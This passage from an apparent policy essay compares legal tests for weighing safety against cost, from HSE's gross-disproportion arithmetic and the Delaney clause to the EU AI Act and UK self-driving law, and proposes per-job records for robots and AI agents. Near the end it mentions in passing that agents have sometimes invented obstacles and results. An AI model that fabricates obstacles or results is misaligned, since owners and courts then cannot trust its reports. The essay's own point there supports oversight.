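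The Delaney clause's ban still covers other additives and colourings, although many newspapers reported that Congress had repealed the clause. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) withdrew approval for the dye Red No. 3 in food and medicines taken by mouth "as a matter of law". High doses had caused cancer in male rats through a hormonal process that doesn't occur in humans, and the agency said the evidence didn't support claims of a risk to people. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to change their recipes, and drug manufacturers until 18 January 2028.

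### Gross disproportion

Under British law, acceptable cost is judged case by case, but the employer must justify the judgement. The usual authority is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a claim by the widow of a miner who died in a roof fall. According to a note on the case by the social-care charity CASCAIDr (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that securing them had not been "reasonably practicable".

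Lord Justice Asquith explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) how an owner could prove this. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant by comparison. Asquith added that the owner must make this calculation before any accident happens.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 uses the same phrase for an employer's general duty to its staff and its duty to other people the work may affect. The textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* notes that cases from before 1974, such as this one, still influence how people understand the phrase.

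Inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, turn the test into arithmetic. According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, an employer may leave out a measure if

$$\frac{\text{cost of the measure}}{\text{value of the harm it prevents}} > \text{disproportion factor}.$$

An owner who maximised net benefit would use a factor of 1. HSE expects a higher factor where the risk is greater, though it thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely even for a disaster.

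The calculation needs a value for a prevented death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* currently gives £2,264,000 in 2025 prices: £1,694,000 for the loss of life itself, plus £570,000 for lost output, medical care and other financial costs. Economists base the larger part of such figures mainly on what people would pay to reduce small risks to themselves. If 100,000 people would each pay about £17 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay about £1.7 million to prevent one death on average. The figure isn't what any of them would accept in exchange for certain death.

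HSE's worked case is a chemical plant that will run for 25 years. Each year it has a one-in-100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people. HSE's published sum still uses a value from 2003, so the figure here uses the current one. Removing the risk prevents 20 × 25 ÷ 100,000 = 0.005 deaths on average, and

$$0.005 \times £2{,}264{,}000 = £11{,}320.$$

With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to £113,200 to remove the risk, counting only the deaths. HSE also includes 340 injuries, which add about £2,600 to the benefit at 2003 values and so about £26,000 to the spending limit.

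Suppose the company finds a safety system that costs £200,000, which is over the limit. HSE warns that the inputs to such calculations can be wrong by a factor of three or more, so unless the company has already used the most cautious inputs, exceeding the limit by less than that factor is not a compelling reason to reject the system. The company also may not inflate the cost by pricing a deluxe version, and it must subtract any savings the system brings.

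HSE also bars employers from using the arithmetic to avoid established good practice, unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. They can't use it to defend an intolerable risk either, however much the risk would cost to remove. These restrictions resemble the combination of prices and fixed limits that suited the bridge robot, with the limits taking priority.

Under HSE's accounting rules, only costs to the employer count against a safety measure. If closing a lane on the bridge made the robot's work safer, the £30 that each closure costs drivers wouldn't count as a reason to keep the lane open. This favours safety, but it also lets an employer meet its duty with measures that are cheap only because other people pay for them.

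### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission thought this wording weakened EU law. A 1989 directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", with no mention of what is practicable. Its preamble adds that safety should not be subordinated to "purely economic considerations". In 2005 the Commission took the United Kingdom, then a member state, to court.

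The United Kingdom replied that its test was objective and narrow. The employer had to prove gross disproportion, and a struggling firm had to meet the same standard as a rich one because the employer's finances didn't count. The British government also pointed to the country's low number of workplace accidents, although that alone doesn't show which feature of the law was responsible.

In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case, finding that the directive didn't require employers to be liable for every accident regardless of fault. On the employers' duty itself, the Commission had accepted that they needn't remove every risk, and hadn't explained clearly what more the directive demanded. Because the Commission failed to prove its case, the judgment left the British wording in place without ruling that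 employers may always take cost into account. The Commission's concession also suggests that an absolute duty is hard to defend literally, even for the institution arguing for one.

### "As far as possible" and "as far as technically feasible"

Several EU laws require manufacturers to reduce risks as far as they can, but don't mention cost. Whether cost counts depends on how people interpret words such as "possible", and the answer differs between the three laws that matter most for robots.

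The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and would cover a surgical robot, for example. Its first annex requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. A manufacturer can therefore leave out a guard that would make the robot less useful to patients but, on the plain wording, can't leave one out because it is expensive, since the annex compares risks only with medical benefits. The 2012 European edition of the risk-management standard for medical devices likewise stated that the earlier directives left no room for economic considerations. The manufacturer makes and documents the judgement, and for riskier devices an independent certification body checks the work.

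The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Its safety requirements are mandatory, but it allows for cases where the state of the art prevents a manufacturer from meeting them fully. The machine must then approach them "as far as possible". Cost matters here because the Commission's guide to the directive that the regulation replaces describes the state of the art as the most effective technical means available at a reasonable cost, considering the price of that category of machine and the risk involved. A £5,000 sensor might then be reasonable on a £200,000 industrial robot but unreasonable on a £300 lawnmower. The comparison is with the type of machine, so a manufacturer can't use its own lack of money as an excuse.

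Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. The article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by giving users adequate information. Read alone, "technically" seems to exclude cost, since an expensive safeguard can still be technically feasible, but "reasonably" and "acceptable" could allow the provider to consider it. The duties don't apply yet, so no court has had to decide how much weight a provider may give to cost.

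They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

For most of the uses with the earlier date, providers assess their own compliance. A provider must document its risk management, and an authority can ask to see the documents, but the provider is the first to decide what is feasible, what is acceptable and whether it has done enough. A law that doesn't mention cost can therefore let the provider judge cost without having to state that judgement. Under the British test, by contrast, an employer that rejects a £200,000 safety system has to include the £200,000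 in its justification, where a court can see it.

### Comparison with a careful human driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares the safety of self-driving vehicles with that of human drivers, not with the most safety possible. The transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles and lay it before Parliament. The principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for road safety to be better than it would be without them. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

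These two aims can lead to different decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary drivers have 100 serious crashes per billion miles and careful, competent drivers have 60. A self-driving car with 80 would make the roads safer if it replaced ordinary drivers, but it would fail a standard based on careful ones. Keeping it off the road would mean 20 more serious crashes per billion miles until a better car was available. The stricter standard may still be worth having if it leads companies to reach 60 sooner, or if people would reject automated cars after a few crashes that a careful driver would have avoided.

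The comparison doesn't include cost. The government considers cost, if at all, when it decides how to describe a careful driver and how much evidence to demand. A company then has to show that its vehicle meets the standard, and it can't argue that doing so would be too expensive. It commits an offence if it gives false information about safety.

A law that only compares the car with a careful driver lets the company satisfice. Once a car has passed, the comparison alone gives the company no reason to add a £10 part that would prevent further deaths, whereas the gross disproportion test would nearly always require one. A car could also have fewer crashes than a careful driver overall and still be worse at noticing children between parked cars. Ranked rules could reduce this problem by specifying what the car should protect first, but the regulator would still have to test the car in the situations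 where it might do worse than a person.

### Do cost tests let firms price other people's safety?

The usual complaint about cost tests is that the company saves the money while somebody else bears the risk. The company also calculates the spending limit. At the chemical plant, an engineer who estimates the yearly chance of an explosion at one in a million instead of one in 100,000 reduces that limit from £113,200 to £11,320. Explosions are so rare that anyone checking the plant's own record could hardly ever prove the estimate wrong.

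Supporters can reply that the firm doesn't choose the price. HSE estimates that a fatal accident costs the employer £111,200, about 5% of the total cost to society. If the chemical company counted only its own share, removing the risk of 20 deaths would be worth £556 to it. The legal test raises that figure to up to £113,200, about 200 times as much. Without the test, a firm would still put a price on safety, but a far lower one. A firm that would go bankrupt before paying full damages has even less incentive of its own to reduce the risk (the judgment-proof problem).

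The reply answers the complaint about the price better than the complaint about the probability. A court can check the engineer's estimate, but often only after an accident. HSE asks for cautious inputs and for tests of how the answer changes if they are wrong, and it does not let the calculation override good practice. These rules matter more than the exact value assigned to preventing a death, because halving that value would halve the limit, while the engineer's mistake divided it by ten.

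Another objection is to weighing lives against money at all, whoever sets the price. The preamble that the Commission relied on partly supports this view. But the Commission agreed that an employer need not take measures against a very small risk, and an employer can't decide that a risk is small enough to leave alone without some idea of what removing it would involve. The Commission wanted the employer to remain responsible if an accident followed. The employer would then judge the cost and pay for the result. This is a serious alternative to a cost test, but it still involves weighing cost.

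### Do absolute duties protect anyone?

One of two opposite complaints about absolute duties is that officials ignore them when the result would be unpopular. The FDA barred Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 because of the findings in rats, but left it in food for another 35 years, until campaigners petitioned. Anyone who read the clause in those years would have misunderstood what the government was enforcing.

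The other complaint is that enforcing them can make people less safe. The pesticide case is the best documented. Williams described a similar risk with dyes, where the ban applied only to carcinogens. A manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million chance of causing cancer could legally switch to one that was twice as dangerous, with a one-in-10-million chance of killing the user through some other toxic effect. FDLI's *Food Additive Reform* questions whether the clause still has any use, citing the FDA's 2018 withdrawal of several artificial flavours that the agency had itself judged to pose no risk to public health.

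Defenders of a flat ban have a good argument when people can easily do without the product. If a safer dye exists, people lose little when the doubtful one is banned, and the regulator doesn't have to argue with a manufacturer about whether the risk is one in nine million or one in 90,000. A firm can't weaken a flat ban by submitting optimistic estimates. Flemming also expected the legislature to correct the rule as the science improved, which it did in 1996.

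That correction came eight years after the EPA's first attempt, and the less safe pesticides stayed on sale in the meantime. Congress also changed the rule only for crops, leaving the clause in force for flavours and dyes. An absolute duty therefore seems best suited to cases where a good substitute exists and the ban also covers the substitute's dangers. Bridge inspection isn't such a case, because an owner legally required to find every crack could be sure of complying only by closing the bridge, and the village's traffic might then move to a more dangerous road.

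### What a rule for robots and agents could require

An employer that uses a robot keeps its ordinary duties, including the duty to do what is reasonably practicable. But the robot may make the trade-off itself, in the middle of a job, without anyone noticing. The EU AI Act covers part of this problem for high-risk systems, though those duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The right-hand column below contains proposals that none of the laws compared here imposes as a general duty.

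| Purpose | Existing law | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Stated limits | The provider must test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand (EU AI Act) | The owner states a spending limit and a minimum level of safety for every job |
| A record of what the agent gave up | The provider must document what the system optimises for and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements (EU AI Act) | The owner keeps the agent's report of dropped goals and assumed costs for every job |
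| A responsible person | The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it (EU AI Act) | One named person may change the price, the limit or the ranking of goals |

The law already requires some record-keeping. British employers with five or more staff must write down the significant findings of their risk assessments. But a risk assessment describes the work as the employer expects it to go, and the AI Act's documents describe the system as the provider designed it. Neither has to include what the robot decided on a given day, such as the bridge robot leaving nine welds uninspected because inspecting each one would have cost £900.

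A record of each job would fill that gap and let an owner apply Asquith's test at the right time. If the owner records beforehand how much an inspection is worth and how far the cost may exceed that, a court can later compare the decision with what the robot did. An explanation written after a collapse is much weaker evidence. The record should include documents the agent did not write, such as the hire firm's quote and the payment card's statement, because agents have sometimes invented obstacles and results.

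The proposals would also cover agents that the AI Act's high-risk rules mostly leave out, such as those that shop or handle customer complaints. Requiring full records would be excessive for an agent that spends £5 on groceries. A sensible rule could apply above a certain level of spending, or wherever someone other than the owner may be hurt.

Naming a person is useful only if that person can change the outcome. An engineer who is officially allowed to raise the bridge robot's limit but needs three weeks to get £900 approved will probably leave it where it is. The person also needs to hear about the problem while there is still time to act, so the rule would have to require the robot to report before it drops a safety goal and to name who received the report. If the engineer decides against the inspection, the record should show that a person made that choice and what the robot had told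 them about the risk.
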